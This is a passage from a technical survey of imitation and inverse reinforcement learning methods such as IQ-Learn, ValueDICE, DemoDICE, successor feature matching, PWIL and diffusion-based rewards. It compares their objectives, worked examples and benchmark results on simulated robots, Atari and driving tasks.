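Here φ(r) is r minus a penalty. The first term raises the implied reward of whatever the expert did. The second holds down the value of the starting states, which is the most that any policy could collect from them. This stops Q from rising everywhere. Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q if φ is concave and never decreasing. With a table of Q-values, any maximum that gradient ascent finds is therefore global, and there is no second player to train against. If a neural network represents Q, J is no longer concave in the parameters being trained. The earlier proofs have the same limitation.

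The penalty determines how the method measures distance from the expert, as it does in GAIL. Bounding the reward gives total variation, and limiting its Lipschitz constant gives the Wasserstein distance. A penalty of r²/(4α), averaged over the expert's data, gives α times the χ² divergence, Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)²/ρ_E. Garg and colleagues used the χ² penalty for most of their experiments.

With no penalty, J is just the expert's average log-likelihood, by the identity behind ML-IRL, and IQ-Learn would be behavioural cloning. With the quadratic penalty it becomes

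J(Q) = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] − (1/4α) E_E[r_Q(s,a)²]

So IQ-Learn is behavioral cloning plus a preference for small implied rewards. The environment's transitions matter only through that preference. The objective penalizes a high Q-value if it has to come from a large immediate reward, but not if the action leads to a state with a high V.

Garg and colleagues derive this form for training on demonstrations alone, and note that it matches the objective of conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, with every reward set to zero. When the learner can also use the environment, they estimate the starting-value term from its own runs, since the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) along any policy's path telescopes to the starting value. The exact objective is the same in both cases, but the extra data give Q sensible values in states the demonstrations don't contain.

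The penalty also changes the solution. In the one-decision task, where the expert takes the first action 80% of the time, the learner takes it 72% of the time with α = 1 and 79% with α = 10. Random transitions cause a separate problem, because the reward r_Q contains an average over next states but each recorded step has only one. Kang shows that squaring such a one-sample estimate adds its variance to the loss. If V of the next state is 0 or 2 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the squared reward is 0.81 too high on average, so the penalty discourages Q-functions that correctly treat some outcomes as better than others.

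### Continuous actions need an actor

For a robot whose actions are joint torques, V_Q is the logarithm of an integral over every possible torque, and nobody can compute it exactly or sample directly from the softmax. IQ-Learn therefore trains a second network, the actor π, to approximate the softmax, and replaces V_Q with

V^π(s) = E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)] = V_Q(s) − KL(π‖π_Q)

There are again two sets of parameters, with Q trained to maximise J and the actor trained to minimise it. If Q-values of 1.39 and 0 imply an 80% chance of the first action but the actor still takes it half the time, V^π is 1.39 instead of 1.61. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward for reaching that state is then 0.20 too high. An update to Q can therefore appear to help only because the actor has not caught up with Q, just as the reward player in the adversarial game could widen the gap without improving the reward.

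For any given Q, the actor has a fixed target, the softmax of Q. Garg and colleagues update the actor with soft actor-critic, which always moves it towards that target. An actor that followed the gradient of J could move away from it. With the quadratic penalty, φ starts to fall once a reward exceeds 2α. Lowering V^π raises such a reward further, so it can reduce J. Garg and colleagues argue that their update converges to the saddle point given enough steps and that an adversarial update has no such guarantee. Their argument depends on the actor staying close to the softmax, the same condition that ML-IRL places on its policy.

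In practice they also needed standard stabilisers. For continuous control they used target networks, which are slowly updated copies of Q. On the more complex robots they trained the actor at a tenth of the default learning rate. They reported only the χ² version on complex tasks because the Wasserstein version was harder to stabilise there.

### How well IQ-Learn imitates

Garg and colleagues ran their own comparisons. The table gives average returns on simulated robots after training with one complete demonstration:

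| | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3253 | 3305 | 3312 | 3546 | 3533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3080 | 4081 | 3836 | 5077 | 5098 |
| Walker2d | 4014 | 4108 | 3843 | 5134 | 5274 |
| Ant | 2299 | 1438 | 1806 | 4363 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5227 | 5313 |

IQ-Learn also worked from images. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 807 on the Atari game Space Invaders, against the expert's 823, and 320 on Breakout, against the expert's 376. It was weaker on BeamRider, where it scored 3,025 and the expert scored 4,295. GAIL and ValueDICE stayed close to random play on Atari even after a million steps.

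These are large margins, but the comparison with cloning is less convincing. With ten demonstrations, the cloned policy scored 1,345 on Hopper, well under half the expert's return. Other researchers later came close to expert performance on similar robots by cloning a single demonstration with a small change to the training.

### Keeping the Q-values within bounds

Lowering the Q-value of an action the expert never took always raises J, because that value enters J only through V, which J penalizes. Nothing in the objective limits how far the Q-value can fall, since the quadratic penalty applies only to state-action pairs in the demonstrations. In terms of occupancy measures, the best reward against a fixed learner is 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which is at most 2α but has no lower limit. If the learner visits a pair ten times as often as the expert, the reward is −18α, and if only the learner visits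 it, the reward is minus infinity.

Garg and colleagues' implementation for continuous control already departs from their theory here, since it also penalises rewards in the learner's states to make the Q-values more stable. LS-IQ, which Al-Hafez and others proposed in 2023, makes this the starting point and averages the penalty over an equal mixture of the expert's data and the learner's. The best reward against a fixed learner is then

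4α (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

which always lies between −4α and 4α. The price is that the penalty depends on the learner's current data, so the objective changes as the learner does.

Completing the square gives another way to see the method. Up to constants, maximising the objective is the same as minimising

E_E[(r_Q − 4α)²] + E_π[(r_Q + 4α)²]

Training therefore fits Q so that the implied reward is close to 4α on the expert's data and −4α on the learner's.

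Like DAC, LS-IQ includes absorbing states in training instead of setting the value after a run ends to zero. Suppose a walking robot's run ends when it falls, and the expert never falls. Under the mixture penalty, the fallen state gets a reward of −4α at every later step, which totals −400α when γ = 0.99. Setting that value to zero would remove most of the reason not to fall.

Bounded rewards do not guarantee good results. In Diwan and colleagues' tests of TRIRL, LS-IQ scored well below GAIL.

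**Constant rewards.** SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2020) is simpler still. It gives a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the learner takes, and trains a soft Q-function on equal amounts of each, so no network has to learn the reward. But the same state-action pair can appear in both sets of data, and its average reward is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator. Mixing the data therefore replaces the discriminator, and the effective reward still changes as the learner improves.

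SQIL's reward for a pair depends on which data set the sample came from. Garg and colleagues argue that training therefore has no fixed point and can become unstable near convergence. There is a fixed point on average, but the noise around it is largest when the learner matches the expert, because every pair then has a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The noise in LS-IQ's targets of 4α and −4α is largest at that point too. SQIL's rewards are also never negative, so if the end of a run counts as zero, they favour long runs, as GAIL's do, whereas LS-IQ's average reward at a perfect match is zero.

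In Garg and colleagues' tests, IQ-Learn's normalised scores on Atari were three to seven times as high as those of earlier methods such as SQIL.

### ValueDICE

ValueDICE (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) also learns a value function without a separate reward, but its purpose is to reduce interaction with the environment. A discriminator needs samples from the current policy, and collecting them takes many interactions. ValueDICE rewrites the comparison between the policy and the expert so that it can be estimated from recorded data alone.

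It starts from the KL divergence from learner to expert, in a form that holds for any two distributions:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min over x of log E_E[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)]

The best x is the log-ratio of the learner's occupancy to the expert's, up to a constant. Only the last term needs the learner's data. ValueDICE replaces x with the difference between a function ν now and its discounted value one step later:

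x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)], where a′ comes from π

Adding x up along one of the learner's runs gives ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ and so on. Everything cancels except the first term, which leaves

max over π, min over ν, of log E_E[exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)])] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

This requires the expert's transitions, some starting states, and the actions that π would take in them. It does not require running π.

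There are still two players, though. The value function ν is trained to distinguish the learner from the expert, while the policy π is trained to make them harder to tell apart. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy has no simple formula, so the two have to be trained against each other.

Another difficulty, which *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) points out, is that small batches give biased estimates of the first term because the logarithm is outside the average. If exp x is 1 for half the data and 9 for the other half, the correct value is log 5, or 1.61, but averaging the logarithms of single samples gives 1.10. The average over next states inside the exponential adds another bias unless the transitions are deterministic. Garg and colleagues propose a version without the outer logarithm. In their test on a simulated lunar lander, with ten random seeds, the two versions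 performed about equally well, so the first bias does not seem to have mattered much on that task.

### Did ValueDICE really beat cloning?

In the original experiments, ValueDICE outperformed cloning without interacting with the environment. This is surprising, because no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result in *Rethinking ValueDice* and looked for its cause.

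Without access to the environment, ValueDICE compares actions only in states the expert visited, so it has no information about how to act elsewhere. Li and colleagues proved that when γ = 0 and the states are finite, cloning's solution is one of the optimal solutions to ValueDICE's objective. They could not prove this for larger γ. For a related method that minimises the L1 distance between occupancy measures over a fixed number of steps, they proved the stronger result that cloning's solution is the only optimum when there is one demonstration.

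If the two objectives favour the same policy, the difference in scores must come from something else. Li and colleagues found that cloning performed well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. With a small amount of weight decay, it matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert. ValueDICE already used orthogonal regularisation, which keeps the rows of a network's weight matrices from becoming too similar, and it performed poorly without this. Li and colleagues also used a deterministic cloned policy, because a stochastic one scored noticeably lower.

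They explain that one demonstration was enough because the robots' movements are almost deterministic and every run starts from nearly the same position. A clone that starts where the expert started and copies its actions repeats the expert's run, so it never reaches the unfamiliar states in which errors compound. Earlier studies had made cloning look much worse by keeping only one in every 20 steps of each demonstration.

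Li and colleagues also tested this kind of thinned data, using ten demonstrations and allowing the learner to use the environment. ValueDICE failed, while DAC still worked. They think ValueDICE failed because, unlike DAC, it has no target network. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary the target network alone. With complete demonstrations, access to the environment made little difference to ValueDICE.

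They say that ValueDICE is not worse than cloning and that its ideas remain useful. But their findings affect how we should read other results on these robots, including IQ-Learn's. A method that comes close to the expert after one complete demonstration may have done no better than a well-regularised clone could. IQ-Learn's offline tests are more informative here because they used thinned demonstrations. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, IQ-Learn reached expert performance from a single run with only one in every 20 steps kept, and outperformed both cloning and ValueDICE.

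### Building the policy into the discriminator

Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting (ASAF), which Barde and others proposed in 2020, keeps the discriminator but does without reinforcement learning. The discriminator is not a free-standing network. It has the form

D = π̃/(π̃ + π)

where π is the learner's current policy and π̃ is a new policy to be trained. Training D to separate the expert's data from the learner's changes π̃, and the best π̃ is the expert's policy. The learner then adopts π̃ and the process repeats.

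Suppose the learner in the one-decision task takes each action half the time. The optimal discriminator then outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.615, for the first action. π̃ can produce this output only if it assigns that action the expert's probability of 0.8, so a single round of classification recovers the expert's policy.

In longer tasks, the formula is exact if D compares whole runs. A run's probability is the product of its action and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. But the ratios for individual actions multiply over a run, so the total can become extreme. In a run of 100 independent choices like the one above, with 80 first actions and 20 second ones, the expert's policy is over 200 million times more likely than the learner's to have produced the run. The discriminator is then almost certain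 about every run, and its gradient nearly vanishes.

Comparing single steps avoids this but ignores how often each policy visits a state. In the A/B example, a learner whose probability of staying is 0.5 moves to a probability of 0.76 after one round instead of 0.8, because it visits A less often than the expert does. Further rounds can correct the error, but each needs new data from the learner. ASAF therefore still alternates between collecting data and classifying it, but it never has to search for a policy that earns high rewards.

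### Solving for the policy in advance

If all the data are already recorded, it is possible to remove the policy from the optimisation altogether. The DICE family (short for distribution correction estimation) includes several methods that do this. DemoDICE, by Kim and others (2022), uses a few expert demonstrations together with a larger collection U of recordings of mixed quality. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, set out its objective, which is to maximise

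−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) − c KL(ρ_π‖ρ_U)

The second term keeps the learner near behaviour that the recordings cover, and c sets its strength. This is not a convex problem in the policy, but it is convex in the occupancy measure, subject to the flow constraints. Attaching a multiplier ν(s) to the constraint for each state and solving for the occupancy measure leaves a problem in ν alone:

min over ν of (1−γ) E[ν(s₀)] + (1+c) log E_U[exp(A(s,a)/(1+c))]

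A(s,a) = log(ρ_E/ρ_U) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ν(s′) − ν(s)

Here log(ρ_E/ρ_U) acts as a reward, ν as a value function, and A as the advantage of an action over the state's usual value. At the solution, each recorded state-action pair has weight exp(A/(1+c)), and the learner uses these weights to run behavior cloning on the recordings.

Suppose each action makes up half of the recordings in the one-decision task. With c = 0, the two actions have weights of 1.6 and 0.4, and weighted cloning takes the first action 80% of the time, as the expert does. With c = 1, the weights are closer together, and it takes the first action 67% of the time.

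Training first fits a classifier to estimate log(ρ_E/ρ_U), then fits ν, and then fits the policy. Both data sets are fixed, so no stage changes the problem that an earlier one solved. This makes training more stable than in ValueDICE, but the objective still takes the logarithm of an average, so it has the same bias in small batches. The learner also can't use good behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

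Chu and colleagues extend the method to cases where most of the data come from a different robot or simulator. Their algorithm, AdaptDICE, learns to translate states and actions from the new setting into those of the old one, choosing translations under which the old value function remains consistent. It then mixes the old and new weights, relying more on whichever has the smaller estimated error. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed the alternatives, with as few as one expert demonstration in the new setting.

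### Recovering values in sequence

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on PIRO, use a similar sequence of stages to recover a reward in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. Their method, LFIRL, first clones the expert with a diffusion model trained to remove noise from the expert's actions.

For a softmax policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). V does not depend on the action, so log π and Q change in the same way as the action changes. The diffusion model estimates this rate of change, known as the score. LFIRL then has three stages:

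1. Train Q so that its slope with respect to the action matches the score, and so that the expert's actions have higher values than slightly altered ones. Then fit V to Q.
2. Add an offset b(s) to the values in each state. The slope contains no information about b, so LFIRL chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give absorbing states a value of zero. It then fits V again.
3. Train a reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

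Fitting V requires an average over continuous actions. LFIRL fits V by minimising the average of exp(Q−V) − (Q−V) − 1 over actions from a simple reference policy. At the minimum, exp(Q−V) averages 1, which defines the soft value relative to that policy. The method needs some recorded data from the reference policy as well as the demonstrations.

The second stage chooses b, which the data cannot determine. Changing b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is reward shaping, so the demonstrations fit equally well whatever b is. In the A/B example, the expert's behaviour fixes the difference between the two Q-values in A at 1.39. Choosing b(A) to minimise the squared rewards over the expert's data gives rewards of about 0.02 for leaving and −0.06 for staying. The method would give the same rewards if the expert's true reward for leaving were 1.

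Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, and the tasks of pushing a T-shaped block and turning a pen with a robotic hand. They did five runs per method. The table shows training times in hours, including training for the diffusion model.

| | IQ-Learn | Fastest existing method | LFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 6.88 | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| Medium maze | 10.10 | 2.65 | 1.07 |
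| Large maze | 10.88 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen | 13.72 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| Block pushing | 8.55 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Pen | 14.88 | 3.79 | 1.71 |

LFIRL is 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative, but it produces a reward, whereas IQ-Learn produces a policy. Getting a policy that maximises LFIRL's reward still requires running reinforcement learning, as the researchers did for the mazes and the kitchen.

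LFIRL's rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true rewards, at 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL, 0.64 for ValueDICE and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.99 for IQ-Learn on Hopper, but the tasks and the measure were different. Chen and colleagues compared rewards for individual state-action pairs, whereas Garg and colleagues compared total rewards over whole runs, which cancels much of the effect of shaping.

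Removing the offset made results worse on every task in that test, so keeping rewards small appears a reasonable guess for these environments. Performance also fell with fewer demonstrations, because the first stage relies on expert actions to anchor Q. Chen and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves and did not include PIRO.

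## Can the comparison with the expert be fixed or computed directly?

Adversarial methods train a discriminator to search for a reward that separates the learner from the expert. Other methods replace this search with a formula, an assignment between the learner's data and the expert's, or a model of the expert's data alone. Researchers usually call these methods non-adversarial, although in most of them the reward still changes as the learner does.

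### Matching successor features

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) introduced successor feature matching (SFM) in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. Like the apprenticeship methods, SFM assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Successor features are the discounted totals of those features that a policy can expect after taking an action:

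ψ_π(s,a) = E_π[Σ γ^k φ(s_{t+k}) | s_t = s, a_t = a]

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s. For the reward w·φ(s), the Q-value is w·ψ_π(s,a), so a learner that has computed ψ_π(s,a) can evaluate its actions under any weights w. Averaging ψ over starting states gives ψ_π for the learner and ψ_E for the expert, and the expert's return exceeds the learner's by w·(ψ_E − ψ_π).

An adversary would choose the w of length 1 that makes this gap as large as possible. The gap equals ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and ψ_E − ψ_π. It is largest when w points along ψ_E − ψ_π, as in Abbeel and Ng's game, and it then equals ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖. SFM therefore still has an adversary, but it computes the adversary's best response with a formula.

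In the A/B example, let one feature be 1 in A and the other be 1 in B. If w is not rescaled to length 1, the implied reward for a learner that stays with probability 0.5 is 1.75 in A and −1.75 in B. If the learner instead stays with probability 0.9, the reward in A becomes −1.69. The reward changes with the policy, as it does in GAIL.

The policy update nevertheless improves a single objective. If θ stands for the policy's parameters,

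∇_θ ½‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖² = −(ψ_E − ψ_π)·∇_θ ψ_π

The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary policy gradient for the reward w·φ(s), with w held fixed at ψ_E − ψ_π. A small step that increases the return under the current reward therefore also brings ψ_π closer to ψ_E.

In the one-decision task, with a feature that is 1 for the first action, w equals 0.8 − p. Starting from p = 0.70 with η = 0.1, the distance from 0.8 shrinks by 10% per step instead of growing in a spiral. Small steps are still necessary, because a learner that fully optimised each reward would jump between always and never taking the first action. The reward also has to use an up-to-date estimate of the learner's features. If that estimate corrects only 10% of its error at each step, p overshoots to about 0.83 before settling.

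Jain and colleagues estimate the expert's totals from the demonstrations and learn ψ_π(s,a) from a replay buffer. They estimate the average of the learner's ψ_π over starting states by averaging ψ_π(s,a) − γψ_π(s′,a′) over the buffer and dividing by 1−γ. In their proof, this average weights early steps more heavily, as an occupancy measure does. But uniform samples from long runs give roughly the average of ψ_π over all visited states, which may differ from its average over starting states.

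They tested SFM on ten simulated tasks with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a cheetah. Each learner had one demonstration and a million interactions, and every run lasted 1,000 steps, so no method could benefit from a reward that favours long or short runs. SFM used only the expert's states, as did three of its competitors. Averaging the reported returns over the ten tasks gives:

| Method | Uses expert's actions | Average return | With a weaker policy optimiser |
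|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO (GAIL on state transitions) | No | 676 | 562 |
| Adversarial moment matching | No | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO | No | 613 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | 139 | – |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 122 | – |

SFM had the highest average return on six of the ten tasks. It was also more consistent between runs, with an average standard deviation of 62, compared with 214 for GAIfO. The results for IQ-Learn are harder to interpret, because it came close to the expert with one demonstration in Garg and colleagues' own tests.

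The choice of features affects performance and stability. SFM learns φ during training, and the version in the table learned features that help predict the next state. Random features lowered the average return to 553. Features trained adversarially to separate the learner from the expert gave an average of 731 and roughly tripled the standard deviation, even with a gradient penalty. The results support the claim that solving for w directly works well when the features are not trained adversarially. This is weaker than Jain and colleagues' claim that SFM is no less stable than the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it.

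Matching averages can also miss large differences in behaviour. If speed is the only feature, a car that always travels at 20 metres per second matches an expert that spends half its time at 10 and half at 30.

### Assigning the learner's steps to the expert's

Adversarial methods estimate the Wasserstein distance in its dual form, by searching for the Lipschitz function that best separates learner and expert. The equivalent primal form searches for the assignment of the learner's probability to the expert's that minimises the average distance the probability moves. An algorithm based on the primal form minimises over both policies and assignments, so it has no inner maximisation.

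Finding the best assignment requires the whole run, but reinforcement learning works better with a reward at every step. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL) with a greedy assignment. Each of the D expert state-action pairs is like a hole with capacity 1/D, and each of the learner's T steps is like a pile of earth of size 1/T. When the learner takes a step, PWIL moves its pile to the nearest holes that still have room. The penalty for the step is the amount of earth moved times the distance.

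Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 2 and 5 on a line, and the learner visits 0, 3 and 2 in that order. The greedy rule assigns 0 to 0 and 3 to 2, which leaves the learner's final 2 to go to 5. The total distance is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The best assignment, which requires knowing the whole run, sends 3 to 5 and 2 to 2, for a total of 2. The greedy total can never be smaller than the best one, because the Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all assignments, including the greedy one. Pushing the greedy total to zero therefore pushes the Wasserstein distance to zero. In Dadashi and colleagues' experiments, the two stayed close throughout training.

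The reward is an exponential function of the cost c:

r = 5 exp(−5Tc/√d)

where d is the combined number of state and action dimensions. It needs no training, since the demonstrations and a distance between state-action pairs determine it completely. The same run always earns the same rewards. Within a run, however, a pair can earn less on a second visit because its nearest hole is already full. The reward depends on the history, which a policy that observes only the current state cannot see.

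On six MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each, PWIL ended with higher returns than DAC on Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, about the same on Walker2d, and lower on Reacher. With one demonstration, keeping only every twentieth step, PWIL consistently scored over 7,000 on Humanoid, which is enough for the simulated humanoid to run. DAC did poorly on Humanoid even after an extensive hyperparameter search, but it learned from fewer interactions on three of the other tasks. PWIL's reward is always positive, which favours long episodes, but that cannot explain its lead on Half-Cheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

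PWIL depends heavily on its distance measure, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Without this scaling, performance fell significantly on every task except Hopper.

Another way to use an assignment is to average the expert frames that match the learner's current motion and reward the learner for being near the average. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* that this can erase the movement. If a leg swings forwards in half of the matched frames and backwards in the other half, the leg is still in the average. They instead train a network to score each short motion history, using optimal transport between the learner's latest data and the expert's. The score can be low at the average motion and high on either side of it.

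The researchers refit the network after every batch of experience, so the reward changes even though there is no discriminator. In simulation, a G1 humanoid learned to walk from one short clip. It reached 0.73 metres per second when runs began in poses from the clip, and 0.34 when they began in a fixed standing pose. Training the network on points between the learner's data and the expert's, as well as on the learner's own data, reduced falls from 243 to 129 in 1,024 test runs that began in the standing pose. However, the researchers used only one training seed.

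### Smoothing the expert's data with noise

A density model can also supply a reward by giving high scores to behaviour that is common in the demonstrations. But an exact model of the expert's data gives zero density to most of what an untrained learner does. Adding random noise to the demonstrations spreads their density over the whole space.

Suppose the expert is always at position 0 on a line. Without noise, the log-density is minus infinity everywhere else, so a learner at position 3 gets no information about which way to move. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, it rises from −4.5 at position 3 to −2 at position 2, −0.5 at position 1 and 0 at the expert's position, so every step towards the expert improves the reward.

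This benefit comes from the noise, so it doesn't require giving up the classifier. If we added the same noise to both players' positions, the best discriminator's log-odds would be 4.5 − 3x, which also increases steadily as x approaches 0.

Too much noise removes detail. If the expert spends half its time at −1 and half at 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 merges the two peaks into one at 0, which the expert never visits.

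In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) learn the reward once, before training the policy. They add noise to pairs of consecutive expert states and train a network whose slope points from each noisy pair back towards the original. On average, this slope equals the slope of the noisy data's log-density, so the network's output, called the energy, can serve as the reward. Training the network requires no data from the learner and no recorded actions.

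The learner starts with the reward for a high noise level, switches to a lower one when its return has improved enough, and can switch back if its return gets worse. These switches make the reward change again, and Diwan and colleagues found that returns often dropped after them. They suggest that the learner is sometimes still outside the region that the sharper reward covers. But NEAR computes the reward for every noise level by dividing the same energy function by the noise level, so a switch only rescales the reward. Rescaling alone cannot change which policy is best, although NEAR's step for keeping rewards within bounds may.

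The researchers compared NEAR with AMP, the adversarial method, on humanoid motions from motion capture. The table shows the average error in body position, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
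| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness of movement on four of the six motions, but its position error was higher on four and varied more between runs on five. This is poor evidence that learning the reward in advance makes the outcome more stable. NEAR did worst relative to AMP when it had only one clip, probably because estimating a density takes more data than training a classifier. It also scored lowest in the later tests of TRIRL.

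*Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models for regression instead of classification. Its method, SMILING, trains one denoising model on the expert's states and another on the learner's. The cost of a state is the expert model's squared error in predicting the added noise minus the learner model's, averaged over noise levels. A state therefore has a high cost when the learner's model predicts the noise well and the expert's model does not. The subtraction is necessary because even a perfect model cannot predict random noise exactly.

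The average of this cost over the learner's states measures the squared difference between the slopes of the two log-densities. If the expert is at 0 and the learner is at x, with noise of standard deviation 1, the slopes differ by x everywhere, so the average cost is x². It falls as the learner approaches the expert, even though their original positions never overlap.

SMILING fits the expert's model once but refits the learner's model every round, on data from all previous policies. The problem is still formally minimax, because subtracting the smallest error any learner model can reach is the same as maximising over models. But this maximisation is a standard regression with a finite target, whereas a discriminator's log-odds can grow without limit.

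Wu and colleagues proved that the learner's shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the task, and that it is smaller when the expert's or the learner's return varies little. They report that SMILING outperformed adversarial and discriminator-free methods on several control problems. Simulated humanoids trained with it learned to walk, sit, crawl and move between poles using only the expert's states. Jain and colleagues also trained a stochastic version of SFM, which averaged 775 on their ten tasks, although Wu and colleagues object that SFM can optimise only deterministic policies.

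Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, apply denoising to the expert's actions instead of its states. As in LFIRL, the slope of the log-density then gives the slope of the soft Q-function. They report that the resulting reward trains new policies better than adversarial IRL does.

### Following a recorded path

The simplest fixed reward measures how far the learner is from where the expert was at the same moment. *DriveMLP* trains a driving policy this way. Its position reward is exp(−α₁δ/κ), where δ is the distance between the two cars and κ is how far the expert moved in the last step. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when the expert is stationary. A second exponential rewards matching the expert's speed.

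The researchers trained the same network in four ways and scored it on a standard set of urban driving scenarios:

| Training method | Other cars replay their recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning combined with reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Distance from the expert's path | 90.4 | 86.5 |

On a simpler highway simulator, AIRL performed about as well as the distance reward but needed three times as many training steps. The distance reward contains more information than AIRL's discriminator because it specifies where the expert was at each moment in each scenario.

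It is also valid in fewer situations. During training, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the learner does. If they reacted, the expert's path might no longer be a sensible target. Training runs therefore end with a penalty if the learner collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording.

Similar rewards for humanoid robots require someone to align the robot's motion with the recording in time. In *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors*, Cheng (2026) adds that tracking a person frame by frame can make a robot less stable, because its body and joint limits differ from the person's. *Booster Lab* (2026), which describes a system for training humanoids to walk, treats tracking and adversarial rewards as complementary, with different strengths in fidelity and adaptability.

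A distance reward doesn't lead the learner to reproduce the expert's variety either. Suppose that in identical situations the expert chooses the left and right lanes equally often. Let y be the reward for driving midway between them. If the learner always picks one lane, it earns 1 when the recording matches and y² when it doesn't, for an average of (1 + y²)/2. This is always at least y, so the learner avoids the middle. But always driving on the left earns as much as copying the expert's even mixture, so the reward gives the learner no incentive to use both lanes.

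### Maximising a fixed reward without matching the expert

With a fixed reward, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the reward and policy cannot chase each other in circles. But the policy with the highest return may not resemble the expert. Suppose the reward in the A/B example is log ρ_E(s,a), the log-density of the expert's own behaviour:

| | Expert's occupancy | Reward |
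|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.286 | −1.25 |
| A, leave | 0.071 | −2.64 |
| B | 0.643 | −0.44 |

The reward peaks in B, where the expert spends most of its time. A learner that immediately leaves A earns an average reward of −0.66 per step, while the expert's policy earns −0.83. The learner therefore scores better by going straight to B than by imitating the expert perfectly.

An entropy bonus only partly corrects this. The best policy with the bonus stays in A with probability 0.51, still well below the expert's 0.8. The following identity shows why:

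−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π log ρ_E − Σ ρ_π log ρ_π

The first sum is the learner's average reward. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, which depends on how the learner spreads its time over states as well as actions. Including this entropy means adding −log ρ_π(s,a) to the reward, and this term changes whenever the policy does.

SFM, PWIL and SMILING each make behaviour less rewarding when the learner already does too much of it. SFM subtracts the learner's feature totals, PWIL uses up expert samples as it matches them to the learner's behaviour, and SMILING subtracts the learner model's error. The fixed reward log π_E(a|s), which Arenz and Neumann's method ends with, is an exception, but a learner that knows π_E has already cloned the expert.

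Dadashi and colleagues tested the effect of limiting each hole's capacity by removing the limit. The reward then depended only on the distance to the nearest expert pair, however often the learner had already visited it. Performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah.

Errors in a fixed reward also persist throughout training. If a learned energy function is too high in states the demonstrations never reached, the learner may find those states and stay there. A discriminator that continues training on the learner's data would soon classify this behaviour as the learner's and lower the reward for it.

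## Can the learned reward be used again?

A recovered reward is most useful in conditions that the demonstrations never covered. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for decades, so its records contain little evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and others (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate other tax rates. Barnes and others similarly inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

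A learned reward may stop working when the environment changes, or it may fail even in the original environment when a new policy trains on it from scratch.

### A perfect match leaves no reward

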